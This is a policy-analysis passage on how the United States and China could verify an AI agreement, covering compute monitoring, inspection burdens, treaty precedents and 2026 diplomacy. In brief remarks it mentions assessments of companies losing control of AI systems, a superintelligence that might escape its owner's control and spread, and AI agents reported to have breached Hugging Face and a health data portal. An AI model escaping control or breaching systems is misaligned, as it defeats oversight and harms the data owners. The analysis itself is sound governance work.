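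Even if both sides trust the design, a factory could alter the product. Inspectors from both sides would therefore watch production, send processors to randomly chosen laboratories for testing, and take a few finished devices apart. If they examine each device with probability *q*, the chance that they examine at least one of *n* faulty devices is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If they examine one device in 1,000, they have a 63 per cent chance of discovering a batch of 1,000 faulty devices and a 95 per cent chance of discovering a batch of 3,000.

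Commercial chips already have the security features on which such a device would be based, but the complete device does not exist. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that adding one to existing chips would take one to three years, and that new chips with stronger security would take two to five, including the time to replace enough of the old ones. Baker and colleagues think that devices outside the chip, such as network taps that copy the data passing between chips, could also be fitted to existing equipment. They expect that governments could get around both kinds of device until engineers have made substantial progress on them.

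### Confirming compliance without learning secrets

Inspection would give each country a good opportunity to spy on the other. An American company would worry that inspectors could learn its training methods, and the Chinese government would worry that they could see what its agencies ask their models. An inspection method that exposed either would probably be unacceptable, even if it detected every breach of the agreement.

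*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes keeping the data at the site unless an auditor asks for it. Devices on every cable into and out of a data centre would compute a hash of the traffic, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The auditor would receive only the hashes. Later the auditor could pick some at random and require the operator to send the matching data to a sealed facility, which would check the data and report whether it complied. The operator could not substitute different data, because the hash would no longer match. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a similar arrangement for the whole data centre and lists the privacy of AI users among its aims. This design is still at an early stage, and the paper invites experts to look for flaws before anyone tests it in a laboratory.

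Human inspectors are available sooner but cannot forget what they have seen. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors who read code might have to live at the site and accept limits on contact with their home country for a time. If AI is advancing quickly, the secrets they know could be out of date within months or a couple of years.

Plan A instead removes most of the secrecy. A researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues in Planned Obsolescence that checking a rule would be almost trivial if outsiders could see everything the companies' own researchers saw. The researcher had recently helped assess the risk of companies losing control of their AI systems. For that assessment, METR had to choose its questions in advance and show why each was relevant, and the companies could remove sensitive information from the results. A friend of the researcher compared this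 to inspecting a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owner whether any doors might be unlocked.

Full openness would also destroy valuable trade secrets and give away much of the American lead, as the METR researcher acknowledges. The American objection to sharing technology therefore applies to full openness, but much less to hashes and sealed facilities. If the United States wanted to keep its lead, it would have to wait for the more complicated technology or accept less certainty.

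### More American sites to inspect

An inspection rule that treats every site identically would fall mainly on the United States. If China has a tenth as much compute, and its sites are of similar size, it might have ten large sites while the United States has 100. One visit a year to each site would mean ten times as many inspections in the United States. If each country instead received ten visits a year, inspectors would see every Chinese site annually and each American site about once a decade.

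China would have good reason to reject a rule that allowed both countries the same percentage of unaccounted-for chips. If each failed to account for one per cent of its chips, the missing American chips would equal ten per cent of China's total compute. Inspectors would have to account for American chips ten times as precisely as Chinese ones to hold both countries to the same amount of hidden compute.

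Scher and Thiergart take this imbalance to an extreme in a hypothetical scenario set in early 2026. They assume that the United States has about 80 per cent of the world's AI chips. An American company, working with the US government, develops AI that can do almost any job a person could do remotely. China fears that the Americans will use the system to build superintelligence and threatens war. To avoid it, the two governments agree to let China check that American development is moving slowly. Monitoring falls mostly on the United States because China has little compute to monitor. China might also receive the previous generation of American models or part of the economic gains, but its main stake is the right to inspect. An American government would probably accept such terms only if it took the threat of war very seriously.

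The burden of inspections also depends on how much each country would have to change its practices. Friedman argues that China's political system is much less suited to independent audits and truthful disclosure of work linked to the military. Ten inspections in China might therefore require a greater change than 100 in the United States. In the United States, private companies own the laboratories and data centres and could challenge inspections in court.

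Chinese companies also rent compute elsewhere in Asia. The host countries would have to admit inspectors too, and data-centre owners would have to disclose which customers used the chips.

### Plan A and the missing one per cent

Plan A combines most of these methods. Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* describes how the two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips and allow factories to sell only to licensed customers. They would trace existing chips through the records of companies such as Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC. Nearly all chips would then move to licensed data centres, where each government's auditors could install monitoring equipment and check that it still worked.

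The AI Futures Project estimates that investigators could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Friedman gives the target as declaring and monitoring about 99 per cent of the world's compute.

The size of a missing one per cent depends on the total number of chips, which nobody knows exactly. The table below starts from Scher and Thiergart's "millions" of chips in 2024. It treats every chip as an H100 running at 40 per cent of its maximum speed, and uses Belfield's figure of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4.

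| AI chips in the world | One per cent | Power needed | Time to match GPT-4's training compute | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 20,000 | 24 MW | 29 days | 35 hours |
| 5 million | 50,000 | 60 MW | 12 days | 14 hours |
| 10 million | 100,000 | 120 MW | 6 days | 7 hours |

Even the smallest of these stocks could exceed the MIRI draft's limit in a day and a half, but it would probably not be enough to win a race against laboratories with the other 99 per cent of the world's compute. The AI Futures Project calculates that a country that hid 1.5 per cent of its own compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. In China's case, 1.5 per cent would be far less than one per cent of the world's compute, so China might need less time with a stock as large as those in the table. A small error in the count is more dangerous under a halt, when a secret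 project has no competitors, than under Plan A, which lets monitored developers keep advancing.

The danger grows with time in either case. If the compute needed for a given ability kept falling to a third of its level each year, then after four years 1 per cent of today's chips could do what now takes 81 per cent of them. A hidden project would gain that much only if it could use the same advances in algorithms. Alexander accepts that this kind of agreement will stop working once researchers can train dangerous AI on an ordinary university's hardware, which he expects to take decades.

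### Whether checking can replace trust

Supporters of Plan A call it "trustless". Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that this means neither side could break the deal even if it wanted to. Friedman answers that the two governments would still have to trust the original declarations, the monitoring devices, the inspectors, the rules for classifying computing jobs and the people who judge the evidence. Each would also have to trust the other not to use inspections for spying.

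Technology can reduce some of these needs. Inspectors can check declarations against sales records, and a pair of processors, one built by each rival, is safer than a single processor built by either. But people must still judge whether an unusual reading is a breach. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one computing job in 1,000 breaks the rules, and that the monitoring system detects 95 per cent of these but wrongly flags one per cent of lawful jobs. Only about nine per cent of its alarms would be real. Someone has to investigate every alarm and decide when a suspicion is strong enough for sanctions.

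Friedman also objects that monitoring cannot give a government a reason to stay in an agreement it no longer likes. He says the AI Futures Project itself estimates a roughly 48 per cent chance that the deal would collapse or suffer serious damage within ten years. Verification would still give the other side time to respond, but it would not ensure that either government kept its commitments.

Sources also disagree about how ready the technology is. Alexander says that the technology for monitoring data centres would take one to two years to get ready, and discloses that he has recommended grants for organisations working on it. Friedman reports that the project itself is much less optimistic, conceding that many essential systems do not exist and that core work on physical inspection, preventing leaks, accurate reporting and large-scale monitoring has either not begun or is not on track.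 The scenario allows about three years to get from early prototypes to worldwide enforcement. One or two years may be enough to build a working monitor, but equipping nearly every AI data centre in rival countries is a far larger job.

### What governments could check now

How much of an agreement the two governments could verify in 2026 depends on its obligations. The waiting times below are mostly Scher and Thiergart's estimates from 2024, and assume that governments prioritize the work.

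| Obligation | What is possible in 2026 | What needs more work |
|---|---|---|
| Declare large data centres and their chips | Visits, cameras and satellite images, if governments admit inspectors | Secure location reports from chips, at least two years |
| Declare new chips | Inspectors at factories and a register | Tracing the millions already sold |
| Stay below a training cap at declared sites | Inspectors who may read code and job records | Devices that protect secrets, roughly one to five years |
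| Run no hidden project | Intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers, with uncertain results | No method promises certainty |
| Release only models that have passed a test | Inspectors who watch the test | Proof that the released model is the same, one to four years, and better tests |
| Prevent forbidden uses of a model | Little, beyond watching for visible effects | Control of every copy, one to five years for guarded models |

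An agreement could therefore begin with declarations and visits and add a verified cap on training later. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) compares combining imperfect methods to stacking slices of Swiss cheese so that one slice covers the holes in another. This helps only if the methods have different weaknesses, as factory records and interviews probably do. A second device with the same flawed component would not cover the first one's weakness.

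Military AI would be among the last things either government could verify. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, finds workable ways to check many kinds of AI agreement but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices that use AI, especially weapons. Inspectors would have to examine the software of equipment each army wants to keep secret from the other, so the presidents' reported November agreement on military AI is much harder to check than the number of chips in a data centre.

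## What earlier agreements between unequal powers show

Governments have tried to limit other technologies while one country was well ahead. In the five cases below, a weaker party had to decide whether to accept limits and what to ask for in return. The weaker party accepted limits in three cases and refused them in two. China was a weaker party in three of the five. It joined the Montreal Protocol in 1991 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, but it has never agreed to limit the size of its nuclear arsenal alongside the United States and Russia.

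### The Baruch Plan and the order of steps

In June 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and it had about nine. Bernard Baruch, President Truman's delegate, presented a plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every uranium mine and every plant that could make material for bombs, and would search all countries for secret mines and plants. The American report behind the plan proposed spreading the authority's plants among several countries, so that no state could gain much by seizing those on its own territory. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb, would therefore have received a share in civilian atomic technology.

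Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, put forward a plan that reversed the order of the steps:

| Stage | Baruch's order | Gromyko's order |
|---|---|---|
| First | Countries accept the authority, and inspectors survey the world's uranium | Countries ban atomic weapons, and the United States destroys its bombs within three months |
| Next | The authority takes over mines and plants | Each country passes its own laws to punish violations |
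| Last | The United States stops making bombs and disposes of those it has | Countries work out international controls |

Under the sequence Baruch proposed, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and closed its bomb project while the United States still had its bombs. If Washington had then found a reason to keep them, Moscow would have had little left to bargain with. Under Gromyko's sequence, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before it could know whether the Soviet Union was building any. American scientists would still have known how to make a bomb under either plan.

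The two governments also disagreed about the veto. Baruch wanted the permanent members of the Security Council to give up their veto over punishments for violating the atomic rules. The Soviet Union expected, with good reason, that the others would outvote it. When the Commission approved the plan in December 1946, ten members voted in favour and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Dean Acheson, the American official who had overseen the original report, thought Baruch's punishment clause added nothing, because no vote could make a great power submit without a war. MIRI's draft AI agreement addresses this difficulty by keeping the veto and letting either power act on its own evidence.

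The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, 32 months after the vote. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, had thought the Soviets might need as long as 20 years. Americans who believed him had little reason to offer Moscow better terms in 1946.

Better terms might not have won Soviet agreement. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb project in August 1945, his spies had obtained details of the American design, and many historians think he would have built a bomb whatever Washington offered. The failure is therefore weak evidence that the order of steps was decisive, and stronger evidence that access to civilian technology may not satisfy a trailing state that wants the weapon itself.

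### The Washington Naval Treaty and the price of a lower ratio

Japan accepted a formally inferior position in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. It had the world's third-largest navy and was spending roughly a third of its national budget on it. The treaty limited the total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) to 525,000 each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The ratio for the first three was 5:5:3. With a few exceptions, none of the five countries could start building a capital ship for ten years.

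Japanese naval planners had wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage. They believed that an attacker needed a fleet about one and a half times as large as the defender's. At 70 per cent, the American fleet would be below that ratio, at 1.43 times the size of Japan's, but at 60 per cent it would be above it, at 1.67 times. American codebreakers had read the telegrams in which Tokyo told its delegates that they could accept 60 per cent if they had to. The American delegation held out for that figure and got it.

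In return, Japan obtained a limit on bases. The United States agreed not to strengthen its fortifications in the Philippines and Guam. Britain accepted the same restriction in Hong Kong, and Japan accepted it in Taiwan and several smaller island groups. Hawaii and Singapore were exempt. An American fleet sailing to defend the Philippines would therefore have had no major base within about 8,500 kilometres. If the United States could have sent only 60 per cent of its capital ships, because of distance and other duties, it would have met the whole Japanese fleet on equal terms. Japan was mainly concerned with defending its own waters, so the limit on bases was probably worth more to it than another ten percentage points of tonnage.

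The treaty also saved money, and Japan's naval spending roughly halved by the mid-1920s. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the delegation, accepted the ratio because he thought Japan would do worse in an unlimited building race against a much richer country.

Several changes made the ratio unacceptable to Japan by 1934. The treaty had not limited the number of cruisers, so the powers competed in building those instead, and a second treaty in 1930 had to extend the ratios to smaller ships. Prime Minister Hamaguchi accepted that treaty over the objections of the naval staff, and a nationalist shot him a few months later. After the Japanese army seized Manchuria in 1931, war with the United States became more likely, and a fleet large enough only for defence no longer suited Japan's aims.

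Japan's position was also about to get worse. The United States had built fewer ships than the treaties allowed, which left Japan relatively stronger than the limits implied, but in March 1934 Congress authorised the navy to build up to its limits. Japan then demanded the same ceiling as the United States and Britain, and they refused. On 29 December 1934 it gave the two years' notice required to end the Washington treaty. By then its designers were already working on the *Yamato*, a battleship of nearly twice the permitted size.

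Events after the treaty lapsed supported Katō's judgement. In 1940 Congress authorised more than 1.3 million tons of new warships. Japanese planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70 per cent of the size of the American fleet in 1941 to about 30 per cent in 1944. The American oil embargo was a more immediate reason for Japan to attack in December 1941, but the expected decline gave it a reason not to wait, as the theory of shifting power predicts.

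### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its two classes

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, a state that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 counts as a nuclear-weapon state and may keep its weapons. Every other member promises never to acquire any and accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the weaker parties received a right to civilian nuclear technology, and the members agreed to help one another use it. The weaker parties were also supposed to gain security, since each could expect its neighbours not to acquire nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but set no deadline. The United States and Russia have dismantled most of the warheads they had in the 1980s, but none of the five recognised nuclear powers has given up its arsenal. In 1995 the members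 extended the treaty indefinitely, so states without nuclear weapons can no longer press for disarmament by refusing to renew it.

Almost every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. The treaty deserves only part of the credit, because American guarantees also persuaded allies such as Germany and Japan that they did not need their own weapons. India refused to join a treaty that would have given it permanently lower status, and civilian technology from abroad helped it become a nuclear power. In 1974 it exploded a device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

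China first tested a nuclear weapon in October 1964, early enough to qualify as a nuclear-weapon state under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But it stayed out for more than two decades and denounced the treaty as a way for Washington and Moscow to protect their monopoly. When it joined in 1992, it kept its weapons, accepted no limit on their number and opened to inspectors only the civilian sites it chose to offer. Its main new duty was to refrain from helping other countries obtain nuclear weapons.

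China's early record on that duty was poor. In 1995 a Chinese state company sold about 5,000 ring magnets, a part for uranium centrifuges, to a laboratory in Pakistan that international inspectors could not enter. The US government concluded that it lacked evidence that the Chinese government had knowingly helped, so it is unclear whether China's government violated the duty itself or failed to control a company. In May 1996 China promised not to assist facilities closed to inspectors, and it later tightened its export controls and joined the main group of nuclear suppliers.

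China now defends the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its ambassador in Seoul said in November 2026 that countries must uphold the treaty's authority and integrity (The Korea Times, *Chinese Embassy reiterates support for Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty regarding North Korea*, 2026). China also defends the weaker parties' side of the bargain. In October, its disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, told a UN committee that efforts against proliferation should not undermine developing countries' right to peaceful nuclear energy (Xinhua, *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field*, 2026). The treaty is easier for China to support because it allows China to keep its nuclear weapons.

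### The Montreal Protocol and a payment that arrived

In the 1980s scientists established that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, aerosols and foam, were destroying the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited CFCs, but developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year could delay their cuts by ten years.

The delay was not enough for China and India. Both wanted to sell refrigerators to hundreds of millions of people and wanted help with the cost of newer chemicals. China had leverage because of the CFCs it might use later. With about 1.1 billion people, it could have used some 330,000 tonnes a year without exceeding the limit for developing countries. That was roughly a third of world use in 1986.

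In London in 1990, the members agreed to create a fund to pay developing countries the extra cost of switching. It would have $160 million for its first three years, and up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in June 1991 and India a year later. A committee of seven developing and seven industrial countries runs the fund. If the members cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two thirds of the votes and a majority in each group, so neither donors nor recipients can force a decision on the other.

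The agreement also barred members from trading CFCs with countries outside it, which gave countries that wanted to export refrigerators another reason to join. This makes it hard to tell how much the money contributed to China's decision.

The fund also tied payments to results. In 1999 it agreed to give China $150 million over a decade to close its CFC factories. China ended nearly all its CFC production in July 2007, two and a half years before the deadline.

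Some Chinese companies later broke the ban. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that global emissions of CFC-11, which manufacturers had used to make insulating foam, had been rising since about 2012. The following year Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. Annual emissions there were about 7,000 tonnes higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, accounting for 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had meanwhile found 18 Chinese companies that admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper.

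China closed its declared industry early, but illegal production went on for several years. After foreign scientists published the evidence, Beijing sent inspectors to foam factories and closed illegal production sites. By 2019 emissions from eastern China had fallen back to about their level before the increase. Nobody has shown that the central government approved the illegal production, but its inspectors had failed to stop it in the two provinces whose officials had also concealed air pollution.

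Outsiders could find the breach without entering China because the gas drifted to their instruments. They still took about six years from the start of the increase to publish the first evidence.

### China's refusal to limit its nuclear weapons

China has agreed to some rules about nuclear weapons, including the 2024 statement with the United States that humans should control the decision to use them, but it has always refused to negotiate about the number of weapons. The usual explanation is that its arsenal is much smaller. Portal Obronny's *Kontrola zbrojeń po New START*, a Polish analysis, cites Council on Foreign Relations estimates that China has about 600 warheads, the United States 3,700 and Russia 4,400. Estimates above 5,000 each for the United States and Russia include retired warheads awaiting dismantling.

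Most simple limits would preserve this imbalance, as the American and Chinese figures show:

| Limit | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both freeze their arsenals | 3,700 | 600 | 6.2 to 1 |
| Both cut by half | 1,850 | 300 | 6.2 to 1 |
| China stops building and the United States removes 2,000 | 1,700 | 600 | 2.8 to 1 |
| Both have China's present number | 600 | 600 | 1 to 1 |

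Japan had accepted 1.67 to 1. The third row is President Trump's account of China's terms. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) quotes him as saying China had offered to stop if the United States removed 2,000 weapons, which he said would be hard for him. China has not confirmed any such offer. The last row would require an American cut of 84 per cent. In 2020 Fu Cong, then China's senior arms-control official, said China would join talks the next day if the United States agreed to come down to China's level.

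Portal Obronny treats secrecy, China's second reason, as the more serious one. China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, so enough of its small arsenal has to survive an attack for it to retaliate. An inspector's list of sites would help an enemy find those weapons. On this view, a more generous offer would not change China's mind as long as China keeps both the promise and a small arsenal. The argument weakens as the arsenal grows, because enough of a larger force is more likely to survive even if the enemy knows where much of it is.

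The United States has pressed China to join nuclear arms limits anyway. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. Trump turned down a Russian proposal to keep to the treaty's limits for another year and asked for a new agreement that included China, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Groundbreaking significance’: China on Trump, Xi and Putin's first face-to-face trilateral meet*.

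On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen. At a press conference the next day, Trump said that China had agreed to three-way discussions on reducing nuclear risks "for the first time ever", as quoted in TASS's *China agreed for first time for joint nuclear risks consultations*. But Sputnik Türkiye's report on the same press conference, *Şi ve ben yapay zeka konusunda alınacak önlemlerde anlaşma sağladık* (2026), translated him into Turkish as saying that China had agreed to negotiate a reduction in nuclear weapons.

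The Chinese text supports only the first version. According to Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the three countries "will conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing proliferation. The declaration contains no limits, cuts, inspections or dates. The Associated Press report on WFTV, *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says*, quotes the same wording and an American expert who called the statement "far from meaningful arms control" but still a reasonable start. Cyprus Mail's *Trump dampens hopes of nuclear arms deal with Russia and China* (2026) reports that Trump told Reuters on the flight home that a deal to limit weapons would be very hard to negotiate.

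China had rejected talks on numbers only five weeks earlier. On 16 October its foreign ministry said that asking it to join nuclear disarmament talks "at this stage" was unfair and unreasonable, because its forces were not on the same scale as those of the United States and Russia, according to 东方财富网's *特朗普称美国正与俄罗斯、中国就无核化进行对话 外交部回应* (2026). On the same day Li Chijiang called on the country with the largest arsenal to make "drastic and substantive reductions". The Arms Control Association noted that Xi's statement in Shenzhen left out the usual condition that the United States and Russia must first make deep cuts. The omission could signal flexibility, but China has not renounced the condition and could easily restore it.

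Trump's claim is therefore accurate as a description of talks about risk. The talks would be the "first" only in their three-way format. The five recognised nuclear powers have held discussions since 2010, and American and Chinese officials discussed arms control in November 2023. China did not continue those bilateral talks, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. Trump gave no date for the new talks, according to IANS's *Trump says China agreed to nuclear-risk talks* (2026).

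He also predicted that China would catch up within ten years. To reach 3,700 warheads by then, it would have to add about 310 a year. The Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030, which implies adding at least 100 a year. At 100 a year, catching up would take about 31 years. But even this slower expansion gives China a reason to postpone a limit, because it should be able to get a better ratio in 2030 than it could today.

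### The cases compared

| Case | Did the weaker party accept limits? | What it received or could have received | When it would receive this | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | The Soviet Union refused | Civilian technology and American disarmament | Disarmament only after controls were working | A Soviet bomb in 1949 |
| Washington Naval Treaty | Japan accepted | A limit on bases, lower spending and a cap on stronger navies | At once | Notice of withdrawal after 12 years |
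| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Most states without nuclear weapons accepted, but India refused | Civilian technology and a promise of disarmament | Technology early, disarmament without a date | Nearly universal membership, with complaints about disarmament |
| Montreal Protocol | China accepted | Ten more years, money and half the votes on the fund for developing countries | As it closed factories | CFC production ended, apart from a later illegal revival |
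| Three-way nuclear limits | China has refused | No firm offer so far | Not agreed | Talks about risk only |

In the cases where the weaker party accepted, it received at least part of its stake early. The Soviet Union would have had to wait for the part that mattered most to it. This fits the argument that a trailing state discounts promises of later benefits, but five cases chosen from the best-known examples cannot establish a rule, and a different selection would give a different count. Germany, for example, had to accept severe limits on its forces in 1919 and evaded them for years. The cases also differ in many ways besides timing. CFCs, unlike atomic bombs, had affordable substitutes, and that alone might explain the different results.

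### How closely AI resembles them

The Baruch Plan is the closest precedent for an agreement that would end a race before the trailing state had caught up. China would face a choice like the Soviet Union's, whether to open its laboratories while the United States kept its best models, and would likewise worry about being outvoted by American allies. But the United States had a nuclear monopoly in 1946, whereas China's models already trail American ones by months. Washington therefore has less technology to offer and less time before an unrestrained China might catch up.

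A cap on compute would resemble the naval treaty, because inspectors can count chips somewhat as governments counted ships. If the United States has ten units of compute and China has one, a ratio of 5:3 would let China grow to six units without any American cut. Japan came to resent that ratio, but it would be a large gain for China, while a freeze at ten to one would be much worse than anything Japan accepted. But algorithmic progress would make a ratio in chips less stable than one in battleships. The cruiser race after 1922 also suggests that developers would put their effort into whatever the agreement left out.

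Japan was also compensated with something other than ships, a limit on bases that made it safer with a smaller fleet. In AI, a sovereignty guarantee that protected China's nuclear deterrent could compensate it for a lower share of compute. But other countries can see a base in Guam being built over several years, whereas an AI system that could find submarines might be ready before anyone outside the laboratory knew of it.

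The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a precedent for exchanging access to technology for restraint, but the exchange is more dangerous with AI. A country needs special plants to turn power-reactor fuel into a bomb, whereas the same AI model can help design medicines and attack computer networks. Military use of civilian technology, as happened with India's reactor, would be closer to the norm than to the exception, unless the supplier kept the model on its own servers.

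China's place in that treaty also differs from the one most countries would have in an AI agreement. China joined the upper class because it had tested a bomb before the cut-off date. An AI agreement that gave full rights to every state with a frontier model on a set date would give China a similar reason to support it, and would encourage other countries to reach the frontier before then. China would probably resist being put in a lower class as firmly as India did.

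The Montreal Protocol has the best record of these agreements, but its incentives least resemble those in AI. A country that made more CFCs than its rivals gained some sales but no power over them, so the industrial countries lost little by giving China ten extra years to phase them out. In AI, even one extra year might be enough for China to close the gap. The protocol's fund is easier to copy than the extra time. It paid China in instalments as factories closed, and its voting rules protected both donors and recipients.

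A secret AI training run would not release a gas that laboratories in Korea could measure. Evidence of the CFC-11 emissions took six years to publish, and a training run that took as long to expose would have finished long before. China's response in 2018 and 2019 suggests that public evidence can lead Beijing to act against its own companies, at least when the activity matters little to the state.

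China's refusal to join the United States and Russia in three-way nuclear limits is the strongest precedent for expecting it to reject an AI cap that preserves an American lead. It involves the same two governments today, and the United States is asking China to accept limits while China is still building. But a few hundred warheads may be enough to deter a country with thousands, so China can stay behind in nuclear weapons and still be safe. If second place in AI offered no such safety, China would have more reason to fear falling behind under a cap, and also more reason to want the race to stop. A superintelligent system might also escape its owner's control and spread, which an American warhead cannot do. If the Chinese government took that danger seriously, it would have a reason to limit AI that has never applied to its warheads.

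## What Washington and Beijing want and have agreed

Beijing has published much more than Washington about how the world should govern AI. Its main proposals deal with safety, access to technology and a larger voice for developing countries, and none would cap the size of a training run.

### China's proposals

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. In it, China declared that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size or political system, and that AI must stay under human control. China also supported discussing an international AI institution within the United Nations. It opposed exclusive groups, as well as one-sided measures that disrupt the AI supply chain, which in practice means American export controls. Washington had tightened those controls the day before Xi's announcement, though China had probably finished drafting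 the initiative by then.

The Global AI Governance Action Plan followed in July 2025. Its safety measures include systems for testing AI and ways for countries to share information about threats. But it also calls for faster construction of data centres and computing power, and for more open-source AI. These provisions suggest that Beijing did not want all countries to slow AI development.

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the same Shanghai conference. Chinese officials called the United Nations the "main channel" for governing AI and WAICO a "useful supplement", according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025). Each member could develop AI to suit its own circumstances. That principle would be hard to reconcile with a cap enforced by foreign inspectors.

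No country formally joined for a year. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, including Russia, Brazil, Cuba, Serbia, ten African countries and 12 Asian ones, according to The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. The organisation is outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global (2026). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). At least 37 countries have therefore signed, but the United States has not. It is unclear whether the agreement has entered into force.

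China has no veto in WAICO. According to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, a Council of all the members makes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. Two thirds of the members must attend for a vote to count. The Council tries to reach consensus first, and if it fails, a decision needs the votes of two thirds of the members present and voting.

If all 37 signatories became members, 25 would have to attend for a meeting to be valid, and 17 of those could pass a decision, so a minority of members could bind the organisation. China would need eight allies to block a decision at the smallest valid meeting, and 12 if every member voted. It could probably find them among the countries that signed the agreement it proposed, and it hosts the headquarters, so it is likely to have more influence than its single vote provides.

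WAICO's main functions are to harmonise technical standards, make AI systems work together and support open-source development, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) by the RCC, an association of communications authorities from post-Soviet countries. None of these functions would limit what a laboratory may train. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* reports that WAICO's Council can set up working groups and admit any non-member state as an observer. The Council could therefore take up frontier safety later and invite the United States to observe.

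UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who attended the launch, said that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" could not govern AI, as quoted in KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He was speaking in support of WAICO, but his argument also counts against a private bargain between Washington and Beijing.

### What the United States will discuss

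Washington has made no comparable proposal. The Trump administration objects to global rules but will talk to Beijing about accidents.

The United States objects even to bodies that write no rules. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed 40 experts to a panel that will summarise the scientific evidence on AI. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reported that the United States insisted on a recorded vote and objected that the panel exceeded the UN's mandate.

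On 24 September, before his summit with Xi in Washington, Trump said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi urged safeguards the same day, as The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported. Trump's description of China's position was therefore incomplete at best, though neither president was publicly asking for a cap.

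In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reported. A day later he announced that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails". He also told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes both remarks. The remarks are compatible with Trump's Shenzhen speech if he mainly objects to international bodies writing the rules and would accept some rules he negotiated with Xi himself.

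Bilateral talks, which Washington prefers, give China more formal power than WAICO does, because any agreement needs China's consent. In WAICO, its own organisation, China has one vote among dozens. But Washington has so far offered to discuss very little in bilateral talks.

American officials also disagree with China about where the danger comes from. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that any AI-based attack people see comes from Chinese models. That cannot be entirely right, because the agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July ran on OpenAI models. Australia separately said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA.

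Trump's view is not the only one in Washington. In November, just after Republicans lost ground in the midterm elections, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. One member is far from a majority, but her call means Beijing could face different American demands after 2026.

### The talks up to September 2026

The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting, but they set up no way for either side to check that the other was complying.

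In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection by Chinese scholars, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University discusses what could follow from that agreement. He thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, partly because AI might have benefits there. He suggests breaking nuclear decisions into steps and agreeing on red lines for particular steps. He would also ask other nuclear powers to adopt the principle and extend it to other strategic weapons. For now, he advises against rushing into substantive military talks, since verification is difficult and the two sides do not trust each other.

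Trump and Xi said in South Korea in 2025 that they would keep cooperating on AI. When they met in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue, according to Xiao and colleagues. Stan (2026) points out in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that they signed nothing.

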